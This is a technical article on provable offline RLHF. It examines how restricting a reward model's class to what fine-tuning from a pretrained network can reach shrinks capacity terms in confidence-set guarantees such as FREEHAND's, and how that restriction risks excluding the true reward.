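# Restricting a reward model's class to what fine-tuning can reach: smaller capacity terms and the risk of excluding the true reward

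## Learning a reward from comparisons, and the confidence set around it

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people like better. Developers of large language models fit one to human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving a grade, as Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues note in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

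A reward model fitted to finitely many comparisons is wrong somewhere, and training against it favours the responses it overrates. One theoretical remedy is to keep a confidence set of all the reward functions that explain the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, and look for a policy (a rule for producing responses) that does well under all of them. The width of this set depends on the size of the reward class G, the collection of reward functions the method can choose from. If G contains every setting of every weight in a large neural network, the standard formulas give a set too wide to be useful. But reward models usually start from a pretrained network and move only a little from it, so one might restrict G to the reward functions that such training can reach. This restriction increases the risk that the true reward lies outside G.

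### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn a reward from choices, one needs a rule that connects the two. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual one in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses a and b, it sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

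Each candidate reward r assigns a probability to every choice that people made. The log-likelihood L(r) is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats. Maximum likelihood fitting picks the reward in G with the highest L(r). For example, a reward that gave the winning response a 73% probability scores −0.31 nats on that comparison, and one that gave it 27% scores −1.31. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. The guarantees below assume, but do not show, that human choices follow this model.

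The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability, and comparisons cannot reveal the constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the conditions for identifying the scores of a fixed list of items. The scores must satisfy one linear constraint, such as summing to zero, and the comparison graph must be connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two items. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this to RLHF, where comparisons are meaningful only between items that similar training comparisons connect. In language-model data, both responses usually answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well, and a single reward value has no meaning on its own.

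### FREEHAND

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) introduced FREEHAND, an algorithm that uses the confidence set, and proved a guarantee for it. FREEHAND works offline, from a fixed collection of N comparisons. Zhan and colleagues write about trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt with its complete response.

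FREEHAND starts with the maximum-likelihood fit, r̂. It then forms the likelihood confidence set, which contains every reward in G whose log-likelihood falls short of the best by no more than a slack ζ:

R = { r in G : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

Finally it picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in that set, where "best" means relative to a reference distribution of responses:

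π̂ = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over r in R, of (average r under π − average r under the reference).

The subtraction is there because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Without it, the minimum would range over arbitrary constants as well as real disagreements about which response is better. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of responses in the comparison data as the reference.

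*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of why to plan against the worst reward in the confidence set instead of the best fit. Three responses, a, b and c, have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which a beat b. Liu and colleagues apply direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between a and c, so a model that outputs c half the time counts as a solution. Fitting a reward leaves a similar gap, because the data don't constrain the reward of c. But a reward that ranks c last fits the data as well as any other, so it belongs to the confidence set, and under that reward a policy that outputs c does badly.

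Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the last step is hard to compute in general, and suggest replacing the strict limit on log-likelihood with a penalty so that ordinary gradient methods apply. Liu and colleagues regard confidence-region methods as intractable for language models and analyse their own penalised objective. FREEHAND therefore matters here mostly as theory, because it shows how strong a guarantee one can get from the data for a given G.

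### How much slack, and how to count a class

ζ should be large enough that noise in the data is unlikely to exclude the true reward from the set, but small enough to exclude rewards that the data contradict. The right size depends on how well G can fit noise.

If a wrong reward is fixed before anyone sees the data, the probability that its log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than t nats is at most e^(−t). With m wrong rewards, the probability that at least one does so is at most m·e^(−t). Setting this bound equal to a tolerated failure probability δ gives t = log(m/δ), which is enough slack for a class of m rewards.

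Practical reward classes have infinitely many members, but most are nearly identical to others, so we count groups of similar members instead. The covering number at precision ε is the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. Zhan and colleagues use a close relative, the bracketing number. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and it captures a reward if that reward's preference probabilities lie between them for every pair of responses. A bracket's size is the gap between its two functions, summed over the two possible outcomes of a comparison, at the response pair where that sum is largest. The bracketing number N_G(ε) is the smallest number of brackets of size at most ε that capture every reward in G. Because a comparison has only two outcomes, the covering and bracketing numbers are of the same order.

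An example with one parameter shows how small these numbers can be. Suppose the reward is θ·f(x, a), where f is a feature of the response, such as a politeness score, and both f and θ lie between 0 and 1. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so changing θ by t changes any preference probability by at most t/4. A ball of radius ε therefore covers an interval of θ of length 8ε, and 1/(8ε) balls suffice. For brackets, an interval of length w produces a gap of at most w/4 on each outcome, or w/2 in total, so 1/(2ε) intervals of length 2ε suffice. At ε = 1/100,000, this gives 12,500 balls or 50,000 brackets.

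The slack depends on the logarithm of the count, which is 9.4 for the balls and 10.8 for the brackets. With 50,000 brackets and δ = 0.05, the slack is log(50,000/0.05) = log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A reward therefore stays in the set if the observed choices are at least a millionth as probable under it as under the best fit. This is a very demanding standard over 100,000 comparisons, since it allows an average shortfall of only about 0.00014 nats per comparison.

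With d parameters, the numbers of stretches multiply and their logarithms add, so the logarithm of the total grows in proportion to d. Zhan and colleagues prove this for linear rewards. If the feature vectors have length at most R and the weight vectors length at most B, then log N_G(ε) is at most of order d·log(BR/ε). *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) assumes a bound of the same form for classes of policies and describes it as typical for parametric models. Such bounds depend much more on the number of parameters than on the precision ε, because making ε ten times finer adds only 2.3 nats per parameter.

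### The guarantee

Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues sets the slack at

ζ = c·log(N_G(1/N)/δ),

where c is a universal constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward of FREEHAND's policy falls short of that of any chosen target policy by at most

√( C²·κ²·log(N_G(1/N)/δ) / N ),

up to another universal constant under the root. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The remaining factors need more explanation.

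The capacity term is log N_G(1/N), the logarithm of the number of brackets at precision 1/N. It appears in both the slack and the error bound. It is the only factor that measures the size of G directly, and it grows with the number of free parameters.

The constant κ measures how much an error in probability can grow when converted into an error in reward. It is one over the smallest slope of the link function (here the sigmoid) across the possible reward differences. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, then κ = e^(r_max) + 2 + e^(−r_max), which is 5.1 when r_max is 1, about 150 when it is 5, and about 22,000 when it is 10. κ grows this quickly because the sigmoid flattens out. A reward difference of 5 means a 99.3% chance of winning and a difference of 6 means 99.8%, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. Zhan and colleagues also treat a variant in which people compare single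 actions instead of whole trajectories. There κ depends only on how much one action can matter, which may be far less than r_max, but the result needs an extra assumption about how clearly the best action stands out.

C is the coverage coefficient. For a reward r in G, consider its error on a pair of responses, meaning the true reward difference minus the difference according to r. C compares this error in two places:

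C = the largest value, over r in G, of (average error, with one response from the target policy and one from the reference) / √(average squared error on pairs from the comparison data),

or zero if that is negative. It is large when some reward in G can look accurate on the data and still be far off on the responses that the target policy produces. If the reference is the distribution of responses in the data and the target policy produces no response more than 100 times as often as the data do, C is at most 10. If the target policy is the reference itself, C is zero. With high probability, then, FREEHAND does at least as well as the policy behind its own data. And because the maximum runs over G, a smaller class can only lower C, so restricting G may help the bound in this factor too.

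The data must cover whole responses, not just the individual steps. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example in which every trajectory in the data contains two decisive steps, one with action 1 and one with action 2, in either order. One reward function gives a point for each action 1 and the other gives a point for each action 2, so their best policies are opposites. Every trajectory in the data gets exactly one point under both, so no number of comparisons can separate them, even though both actions appear at both steps.

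### Where the assumptions enter

Zhan and colleagues group G into brackets of size 1/N and apply the counting argument above to each bracket's upper function. Because these functions are not exact probabilities and can sum to slightly more than 1, the bound gains a factor of at most e. With half of δ reserved for this step, the slack is log(2e·N_G(1/N)/δ), only 1.7 nats more than in the simple formula, so the constant c in the slack need not be much larger than 1. With high probability, no reward in G has a log-likelihood that exceeds the true reward's by more than the slack.

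It follows that the true reward is in the confidence set, provided that it is in G. This condition is called realizability. Zhan and colleagues assume it, alongside the preference model and the bound r_max, and Pace and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume it too. The algorithm does not test it. The confidence set always contains the best fit r̂, so it is never empty, even if every reward in G describes what people want poorly.

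The planning step also relies on realizability. Because the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy's worst-case score is no higher than its true score. The chosen policy also has the highest worst-case score of any policy, including the target. The shortfall is therefore at most the gap between the target's true score and its worst-case score, so there is no need to bound the error on unusual responses the chosen policy might produce. The bound on this gap comes from the fact that every reward in the set predicts choices almost as well as the true one, with a mean squared error in probability of order log(N_G(1/N)/δ)/N. The constant κ converts this into an error in reward differences on the data, and C converts that into an error under the target policy.

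When the true reward is not in G, both uses of the assumption fail, and a small capacity term is no comfort.

### Eight billion weights

Other researchers have changed several parts of this scheme, but their results still depend on capacity. Pace and colleagues study a learner that chooses which comparisons to request. When it draws them from an existing pool of trajectories, choosing the most uncertain pairs multiplies the reward part of the error by a factor of at most 1, but the same logarithm of the bracketing number remains under the root. They write the slack per comparison, as log(N_G(1/N)/δ)/N, which describes the same set with an average instead of a sum. Liu and colleagues replace the confidence set with a penalty and get an error of order C²·√(capacity/N), with their own coverage coefficient. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* avoids a coverage coefficient by keeping the policy close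 to the one that generated the data, but the number of comparisons it requires still grows in proportion to the dimension d in the linear case.

For linear rewards on a modest number of features this is manageable, and earlier work by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan constructed a confidence ellipsoid around the fitted weights in that setting. For a neural network with every weight free, d·log(BR/ε) is far too large. A reward model with 8 billion weights fitted to 100,000 comparisons has 80,000 parameters per comparison, even before including the logarithmic factor, which would multiply this by about ten.

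In the one-parameter example, with r_max = 1 and the universal constant left out, the error bound is about 0.06·C. No policy can be more than 1 better than another on this scale, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For the 8-billion-weight model, the same formula gives more than 1,400·C. With C = 1, it would take about 200 billion comparisons to bring the bound down to 1.

When all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the log-likelihoods of two rewards on a single comparison differ by at most r_max nats. Unless r_max is above 80,000, a slack of 80,000 nats per comparison therefore excludes nothing, and the confidence set is all of G, including any reward in G that reverses every choice people made.

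The parameter count is only an upper bound on capacity. Many weight settings produce the same or nearly the same reward function, so the true bracketing number could be much smaller. But FREEHAND requires a specific value for ζ that has been proven large enough. Counting all the weights gives such a value, but it is too large to be useful.

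## The class reachable from a pretrained model, and when a confidence set says something

Counting all 8 billion weights treats training as if it could end anywhere in weight space. In practice it starts from one point, the pretrained weights θ0, and stops not far away. Write r_θ for the reward function that a network computes with weights θ. The reachable class is then

G = { r_θ : θ = θ0 + Δ, with Δ in D },

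where D is the set of changes that the training method permits. The phrase "what fine-tuning can reach" could refer to at least four different sets:

- an adapter class, where D holds every change that one kind of adapter can express. With a linear head on frozen features, Δ changes only the last layer. With low-rank adapters, Δ adds a matrix of rank at most r to each chosen weight matrix;
- a norm ball, where D holds every change up to a certain size;
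- an optimiser's reach, where D holds the changes that a particular optimiser produces in T steps;
- a weighted class, where D is wide but simple changes get more prior weight than complicated ones.

### Which of these sets one can count

A covering number applies directly to an adapter class or a norm ball, because the developer can fix D before looking at any comparisons. An adapter class restricts the directions in which the weights can move, while a norm ball restricts how far they can move. An adapter class also needs some limit on distance, because the capacity bound for linear rewards, d·log(BR/ε), grows without limit as the maximum weight length B increases.

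Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, use a norm ball with a separate maximum distance for each layer. They enforce the limit after every update by scaling back the change in any layer that has moved too far. Many developers instead add a distance penalty to the loss. A penalty doesn't define a class in advance, because how far the weights move then depends on the data.

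The set of functions an optimiser can reach is closer to what a developer actually gets, but it is harder to count. The end point of training depends on the comparisons, so the set changes with the sample. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) study such sets in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization*. They point out that the union of the sets over every possible sample can be so rich that the resulting bound is uninformative, so they propose a stability condition instead. When one example in the sample changes, every function in the old set must have a counterpart in the new set whose loss differs by at most β on any input. One of their bounds contains the factor 1 + 2βm for m examples, so β has to shrink about as fast as 1/m for the bound to keep its usual rate.

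A norm ball also gives a crude bound on what an optimiser can reach. If a developer uses plain gradient descent and clips every gradient to length 1, T steps at learning rate η move the weights by at most ηT, whatever the data. With η = 0.00001 and T = 3,000, the weights stay within 0.03 of θ0. A covering number applies to this ball, but it also counts many weight settings that no dataset would lead to.

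Better descriptions of the optimiser's outputs may never give a small enough class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) defines the tightest bound that can hold for all of an algorithm's likely outputs at once, and proves that even this bound is vacuous in the settings it studies. The result does not rule out useful bounds when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or, arguably, an enforced limit on distance.

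Other work analyses the training run instead of a function class. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) track the reward margin, the difference in implied reward between the preferred and the rejected response, as gradient descent changes the output layer on top of a frozen backbone. Two comparisons affect each other's margins only if they share response tokens and have correlated features. Assuming that the features form pairs of well-separated clusters, one pair for each concept in the data, Im and Li prove that after a limited training time all training comparisons very probably have margins between 0.027 and 1.1. The model then ranks every training pair correctly, but it may give the preferred response only a 50.7% probability of winning the comparison. A further theorem bounds the error on new comparisons from the same clusters.

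*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tracks data-dependent bounds through training. Its experiments include a classification head on a large language model, trained on Twitter hate-speech data. In its image experiments, the bounds become looser as the network gets deeper. Results like these concern the model that training produced, which is not enough for FREEHAND, because it plans against every reward that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one.

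In a weighted class, each member has its own capacity term, which depends on its complexity. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) take this approach in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, where each adapter's term depends on the length of its compressed description.

### Why θ0 must not depend on the labels

All four definitions start from θ0, and the guarantees hold only if θ0 carries no information about the noise in people's choices. Zhan and colleagues' proof needs this condition in one step, where they take the upper function f of a bracket and divide the probability it gives to the observed choice by the true probability of that choice. When they average this ratio over the choices people might have made, the true probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of f over the two outcomes, which is at most 1 + 1/N. The cancellation works only if f is the same function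 whichever response won.

Otherwise, the confidence set can exclude the true reward even when G contains it. As an extreme example, suppose G contains only two rewards, the true one and the one that θ0 computes. With one wrong reward to guard against and δ = 0.05, a slack of log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, should be enough. But suppose θ0 has memorised the labels of all 100,000 comparisons and gives each winner a 99% probability. Its log-loss is then 0.01 nats per comparison. If the true reward has a log-loss of 0.5 nats per comparison, because people's choices are noisy, its total log-loss is about 49,000 nats higher, so the confidence set excludes it.

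θ0 may still reflect a great deal about human preferences in general. As Lamb and colleagues put it, the backbone must be independent of the sample but not of the distribution that the sample comes from. Knowledge from pretraining is what allows a small adaptation to be enough. Nor does θ0 have to be any good. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound that holds throughout a ball around a starting point fixed without the training data. That bound depends on the distance from the starting point but not on how well the starting point predicts. A poor θ0 leaves the guarantee valid and makes a good fit harder to find nearby.

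**Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts.** Developers often train a model to imitate example responses before they train it as a reward model, and the examples may come from the comparison data. The cancellation above treats prompts and responses as given and averages only over which response was preferred. So the true reward stays in the confidence set even if θ0 depends on the prompts and both responses. The error bound needs more care because it refers to fresh pairs, on which θ0 may behave differently. Zhan and colleagues note that their proofs also work if the denominator of the coverage coefficient is computed on the N collected pairs. The pairs can then be held fixed while only the labels vary, though the coefficient may be larger.

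This reasoning fails if the developer fine-tunes only on the winning responses. Selecting them uses the preference labels, so θ0 gives the winners higher probability simply because it was trained on them. *GRAM* (2025) avoids this problem in its first training stage, where the model learns to generate two responses to each prompt without preference labels. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) fine-tunes a generator to match the responses in the reward-training data, which also avoids the problem if winners and losers count equally. It also explores a variant in which the generator and the reward model share a backbone and train together. In that variant, only the network before joint training qualifies as θ0.

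The cleanest arrangement uses separate texts for supervised fine-tuning and for the comparison prompts. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) fine-tunes on positive film reviews and takes its comparison prompts from negative ones. The fine-tuned model writes the responses being compared, but this does no harm because its weights were final before the pairs were labelled.

**A backbone already trained on overlapping preference data** is a more serious case, because the labels themselves may have influenced θ0. Such overlap arises easily. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses 150,000 labelled examples, whose prompts come mostly from widely used public preference collections such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Human annotators ranked the responses anew, which helps because under the Bradley–Terry model each label is drawn independently given its pair. A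 backbone trained on old labels for the same pair has learned something about the true reward but nothing about the noise in the new labels.

A leak is hard to rule out when labels are reused. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the developers of Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models, searched for shared eight-word sequences and found that several popular training sets overlapped with evaluation sets. Such a search requires access to the training data. For some base models, the book describes only indirect signs of a leak, such as benchmark scores that rise when training uses random rewards. Lamb and colleagues can say only that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in their backbones' training data.

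The effect of a leak may fade as training continues. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) planted five copies of test questions from a mathematics and a coding benchmark early in a training run of 25 billion tokens, and by the end the inflation of the scores could be close to zero. But they planted exam questions, not preference labels, and a test score is a coarse measure. An illegitimate advantage of 0.00014 nats per comparison, the whole slack in the one-parameter example, can be enough to exclude the true reward.

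The safe remedy is to train θ0 and build the confidence set on separate data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the corresponding rule for priors, which is that a prior may depend on data as long as the bound uses different data. A developer could use half of the comparisons for each, which would increase the error bound by a factor of √2 for the same capacity term.

A language model has no output for reward, so developers usually attach a new last layer with random weights. Gouk and colleagues allow this, as long as the initial weights are independent of the fine-tuning data, because the weights can be treated as constants once they are drawn. Trying 20 random heads and keeping the one that fits the comparisons best violates independence, and so does choosing a rank or a radius after seeing the data. A norm ball must also leave the head enough room to move, because its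 starting value is arbitrary and the useful heads may be far away.

### The constant-reward test

Suppose that θ0 is independent of the labels and the developer has settled on G. The confidence set must at least exclude the constant reward, which gives every response the same value. If the set contains it, every policy scores zero under that reward relative to the reference policy, so no policy can have a worst-case score above zero. The reference policy scores zero under every reward, so FREEHAND could return it, and the comparisons would have led to no improvement.

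The constant reward gives each choice a probability of 1/2, so its log-likelihood is −N·log 2. Let ℓ be the mean log-loss of the best fit, so that L(r̂) = −N·ℓ. The constant reward falls short of the best fit by N·(log 2 − ℓ), and the confidence set excludes it exactly when

ζ/N < log 2 − ℓ.

With an illustrative value of ℓ = 0.5, the limit is 0.19 nats per comparison. This value corresponds to a model that assigns 80% probability to its favoured response in every comparison and is right 80% of the time. The table shows the limit for other models of this kind.

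| Accuracy and confidence of the best fit | ℓ | Limit on ζ/N | Limit on ζ for 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.65 | 0.046 | 4,600 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.082 | 8,200 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 19,300 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 | 36,800 |

The limit cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats per comparison, even for a model that predicts every choice perfectly. The 8-billion-weight class has a slack of at least 80,000 nats per comparison, more than 100,000 times that maximum. In the one-parameter example, the capacity term was 10.8 nats. If every parameter adds that much, then with 100,000 comparisons and an 80% fit, a class can have about 1,800 parameters before its slack exceeds the limit.

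These figures depend on the constant c in the slack. Zhan and colleagues don't specify c, and the calculations from here on use c = 1 for illustration. A larger c would tighten every limit on capacity in proportion.

Some classes don't contain the constant reward. For instance, a small ball around a random head may not include the point where all the head's weights are zero. The confidence set then excludes the constant reward whatever the data are, so the exclusion doesn't show that the data are informative. The inequality is still the right thing to check, because it compares the slack with the evidence in the comparisons and doesn't depend on which rewards belong to G.

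Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose ζ/N is 0.05, well below 0.19, and consider a reward that agrees with the best fit except on one subject, where it reverses every preference. With an 80% fit, each reversal lowers the log-likelihood by 0.83 nats on average. If the subject makes up less than 6% of the comparisons and G contains the reversed reward, that reward stays in the confidence set.

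The error bound is informative only when ζ/N is even smaller than the constant-reward test requires. If C and the universal constant are 1 and rewards range from 0 to 5, κ is about 150. The bound is then below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only when ζ/N is below 0.0011, a limit more than 170 times stricter than the test's. Even if rewards range only from 0 to 1.39, the narrowest range that allows an 80% prediction, the limit is 0.049.

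### What shrinking the class changes

Replacing G with a smaller class inside it can lower the capacity term and cannot raise it, because any brackets that capture every reward in G also capture every reward in the smaller class. The slack falls with the capacity term. However, the best fit in the smaller class can't be better than the best fit in G, and it will often be worse. If ℓ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the limit in the constant-reward test falls from 0.19 to 0.09. A restriction that worsens the fit this much has to halve the slack to leave the developer no worse off.

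Restricting the class cannot raise the coverage coefficient C either, because C is a maximum over the class, but it can lower C a lot. If G contains every possible reward function and the target policy produces some responses up to 10,000 times as often as the data do, C can be as high as 100. In the one-parameter class, where the reward is θ times a politeness score, every error is a multiple of the difference in politeness, so θ cancels from the ratio that defines C. If the target policy's average politeness is 0.9, the reference policy's is 0.5, and the root-mean-square difference within the compared pairs is 0.3, then C is 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3. A rare response now affects C only through its politeness. But a small class does not guarantee a small C. If all the compared responses were equally polite, C would be infinite.

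Realizability, meanwhile, becomes less plausible. Only differences in reward matter, so it is enough for G to contain a reward that matches the true one up to a constant for each prompt. But the one-parameter class can do this only if people care about nothing but politeness. A linear head on pretrained features needs a much weaker assumption, though some fixed weighting of those features must still reproduce what people want.

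The error bound reflects the first two effects but not the third, so it can be small even when the class is far too small. For example, if a developer permits no change to θ0, G contains only the reward that θ0 computes, and the capacity term is zero. With 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05, rewards between 0 and 1, and a universal constant of 1, the formula gives an error of 0.03·C. That figure is correct only if the pretrained network already computes the true reward.

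## Linear heads on frozen features

The narrowest class in common use keeps every pretrained weight fixed and trains only a new last layer. For a prompt x and a response a, the frozen network produces a last hidden state φ(x, a), which is a vector of d numbers called features. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(x, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, a).

As before, B is the maximum length of the weight vector θ, and R is the maximum length of a feature vector. A model with 8 billion weights typically has feature dimension d = 4,096, so training only the linear head leaves about one parameter in two million free. The class always contains the constant reward, given by θ = 0.

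### Counting the class

Zhan and colleagues prove a bound of d·log(BR·N) for linear rewards at precision 1/N, up to a constant factor. With d = 4,096, BR = 1 and N = 100,000 comparisons, this is about 47,200 nats, or 0.47 nats per comparison. The constant-reward test allows 0.19 for a model with an 80% fit and 0.37 for one with a 90% fit, so the class fails in both cases. More data helps because the total slack grows only with the logarithm of N. With an 80% fit, the class passes at about 265,000 comparisons.

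The hidden constant makes little difference here. Moving θ by a distance t changes any preference probability by at most tR/2, because two feature vectors can differ by up to 2R and the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. A ball of radius 1/(2RN) in weight space therefore fits inside one bracket of size 1/N, and by a standard covering argument, at most (1 + 4BRN)^d such balls are needed to cover the allowed weights. This gives a slack of 0.53 nats per comparison, and the class passes at just below 300,000 comparisons. The limit B on the weights also matters little, since tripling it adds only 1.1 nats per weight.

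### Half a nat per weight

The counting argument treats each bracket as a separate chance for noise to produce a misleading result. In a linear class, however, neighbouring rewards respond to the same noise in almost the same way, and classical statistics gives a much smaller slack. By Wilks' theorem, with a fixed number of parameters and a very large sample, twice the shortfall of the true reward's log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. The shortfall averages d/2, or 2,048 nats, and is below about 2,120 nats 95% of the time. A slack of 2,120 nats is 0.021 nats per comparison, which passes the 80% test by a factor of nine.

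The theorem assumes that d is negligible compared with N, but 4,096 weights are not negligible next to 100,000 comparisons. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) showed that when d and N grow in proportion, the chi-square distribution keeps its shape but has to be scaled up by a factor that depends only on d/N. In their main simulation, with 1,200 coefficients and 4,000 observations, d/N is 0.3 and the factor is about 1.5. Expanding the pair of equations that determine the factor gives roughly 1 + d/N for small ratios. For the frozen head that is 1.04, so the slack rises from 0.021 to 0.022.

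This correction doesn't prove that 0.022 is enough. Sur and colleagues assume normally distributed features and labels that are fair coin flips. Their theorem also covers only the effect of dropping a few coefficients, while the confidence set requires the shortfall for all 4,096 at once. Adding the coefficients one at a time and summing the effects suggests that the overall factor is at most 1.04 when the labels are coin flips. The factor could be different if the true reward isn't constant.

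With less data, the correction can change the result of the 80% test. At 13,700 comparisons, d/N is 0.3 and the corrected slack is 0.23 nats per comparison, which fails, although the uncorrected chi-square slack would pass with as few as 11,000. Below 8,192 comparisons, d/N exceeds 1/2, and some weight vector will almost certainly fit even random labels perfectly.

Even where the smaller slack passes the test, it gives only a weak guarantee about policies. If rewards range from 0 to 1.39 and the universal constant is 1, FREEHAND's formula with the smaller slack of 0.021 nats per comparison bounds the policy's error at about 0.9 times the coverage coefficient. With the slack from counting, the bound is 4.3 times the coefficient, which exceeds the full reward range unless the coefficient is below about a third.

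### The confidence ellipsoid

A finite-sample proof can also avoid the factor log N, by using the shape of the likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, did this for a fixed feature map, which they describe as the pretrained model without its last layer. Let Δ_i be the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison i, and let Σ be the average of the matrices Δ_i Δ_i′, where the prime marks a transpose. The distance between two weight vectors θ and θ̂ is then

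‖θ − θ̂‖_Σ = √( (θ − θ̂)′ Σ (θ − θ̂) ).

This is the root-mean-square gap between the reward differences under the two rewards, taken over the data. The confidence set is an ellipsoid containing every θ within a certain distance of the best fit θ̂.

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, apply this result to a problem with two sets of labels, such as helpfulness and safety, where a policy must do well on one while meeting a minimum on the other. They scale the features to length at most 1. When Σ is invertible, their radius is

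β = (A/γ_B)·√( (d + log(3/δ)) / N ), with γ_B = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)),

where A is an unspecified universal constant. The curvature constant γ_B is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over all reward differences that the class allows, which run from −2B to 2B. Its inverse is the constant κ from FREEHAND's bound, with 2B in place of r_max.

Zhu and colleagues write the exponent as LB in their result for pairs, where L is the maximum feature length, but as 2LB in their result for longer rankings split into pairs. Two vectors of length L can differ by 2L, so 2LB is the safe choice. At L = 1 and B = 3, using LB would make the radius 18 times smaller.

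With d = 4,096, N = 100,000, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.20 and 1/γ_B is 405, so the radius is about 82·A. But no two weight vectors in the class can be more than 12 apart in the norm used for the radius, because their difference has length at most 6 and each Δ_i has length at most 2. So the ellipsoid contains the whole class unless A is below 0.15.

Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, showing that for some feature maps no method can achieve a worst-case policy error that shrinks faster than √(d/N). Whether the ellipsoid excludes anything at 100,000 comparisons therefore depends on the constants, the largest of which is 1/γ_B.

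### Where the factor of 405 comes from

The proof compares the noise in the labels, which pulls θ̂ away from the true value, with the curvature of the likelihood, which pulls it back. The basic bound assumes the worst case for both, treating every label as if it were as noisy as a fair coin flip and every comparison as if it lay on the flattest part of the sigmoid. These two cases cannot occur together. If a response wins with probability p, the variance of the label and the slope of the sigmoid at that point are both p(1 − p), so the label is almost certain where the sigmoid is flat.

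If a model's predictions are all 80%, p(1 − p) is 0.16. With this value, a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood turns the chi-square slack into an ellipsoid of radius 0.5, compared with 82·A for the worst-case version.

Latham and Moharrami use this link in an appendix. They measure the noise relative to the Fisher information, which weights each comparison by its p(1 − p), and bound it with Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance. In large samples, the radius then grows with 1/√γ_B, which is 20 at B = 3, instead of 1/γ_B. The refined bound also has an extra factor of about 4B and a remainder term.

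The refinement doesn't help at B = 3. Its leading term is about 175, while a version of the basic bound with explicit constants, also in the appendix, gives 147. The refined leading term is smaller only when B exceeds about 3.3, whatever the sample size. The remainder adds more than 27,000 to the radius, because it grows with the largest Δ_i, measured after rescaling the data to vary equally in all directions. The mean square of these rescaled lengths is d, so the largest is at least 64. Under Latham and Moharrami's condition, the refinement becomes meaningful when N is large compared with about 11 billion. Their lemma takes the smaller of the two bounds, so the radius here is 147.

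The appendix lets a developer compute the radius in this example. The table gives the radius for several values of B, with d = 4,096 and δ = 0.05, and its last column applies the constant-reward test. If the best fit gives either the winner or the loser of each comparison an 80% chance of winning, all its reward differences have size 1.39. The constant reward is then at distance 1.39 from the best fit, so the ellipsoid excludes the constant reward only if its radius is smaller than 1.39.

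| B | 1/γ_B | Radius at N = 100,000 if A = 1 | Radius at N = 100,000 with explicit constants | Largest possible distance | Comparisons needed to exclude the constant reward, with explicit constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 270,000 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 4 | 620,000 |
| 2 | 57 | 11 | 21 | 8 | 22 million |
| 3 | 405 | 82 | 147 | 12 | 1.1 billion |

B = 0.7 is about the smallest limit that allows an 80% prediction. Even at that limit, the provable ellipsoid needs about as much data as the crude bracket count did.

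The appendix also replaces d with the rank of Σ, the number of independent directions in which the compared responses differ. This could shrink the radius a lot if the features are redundant. But at B = 3 and N = 100,000, the radius falls below 12 only if the rank is 23 or less.

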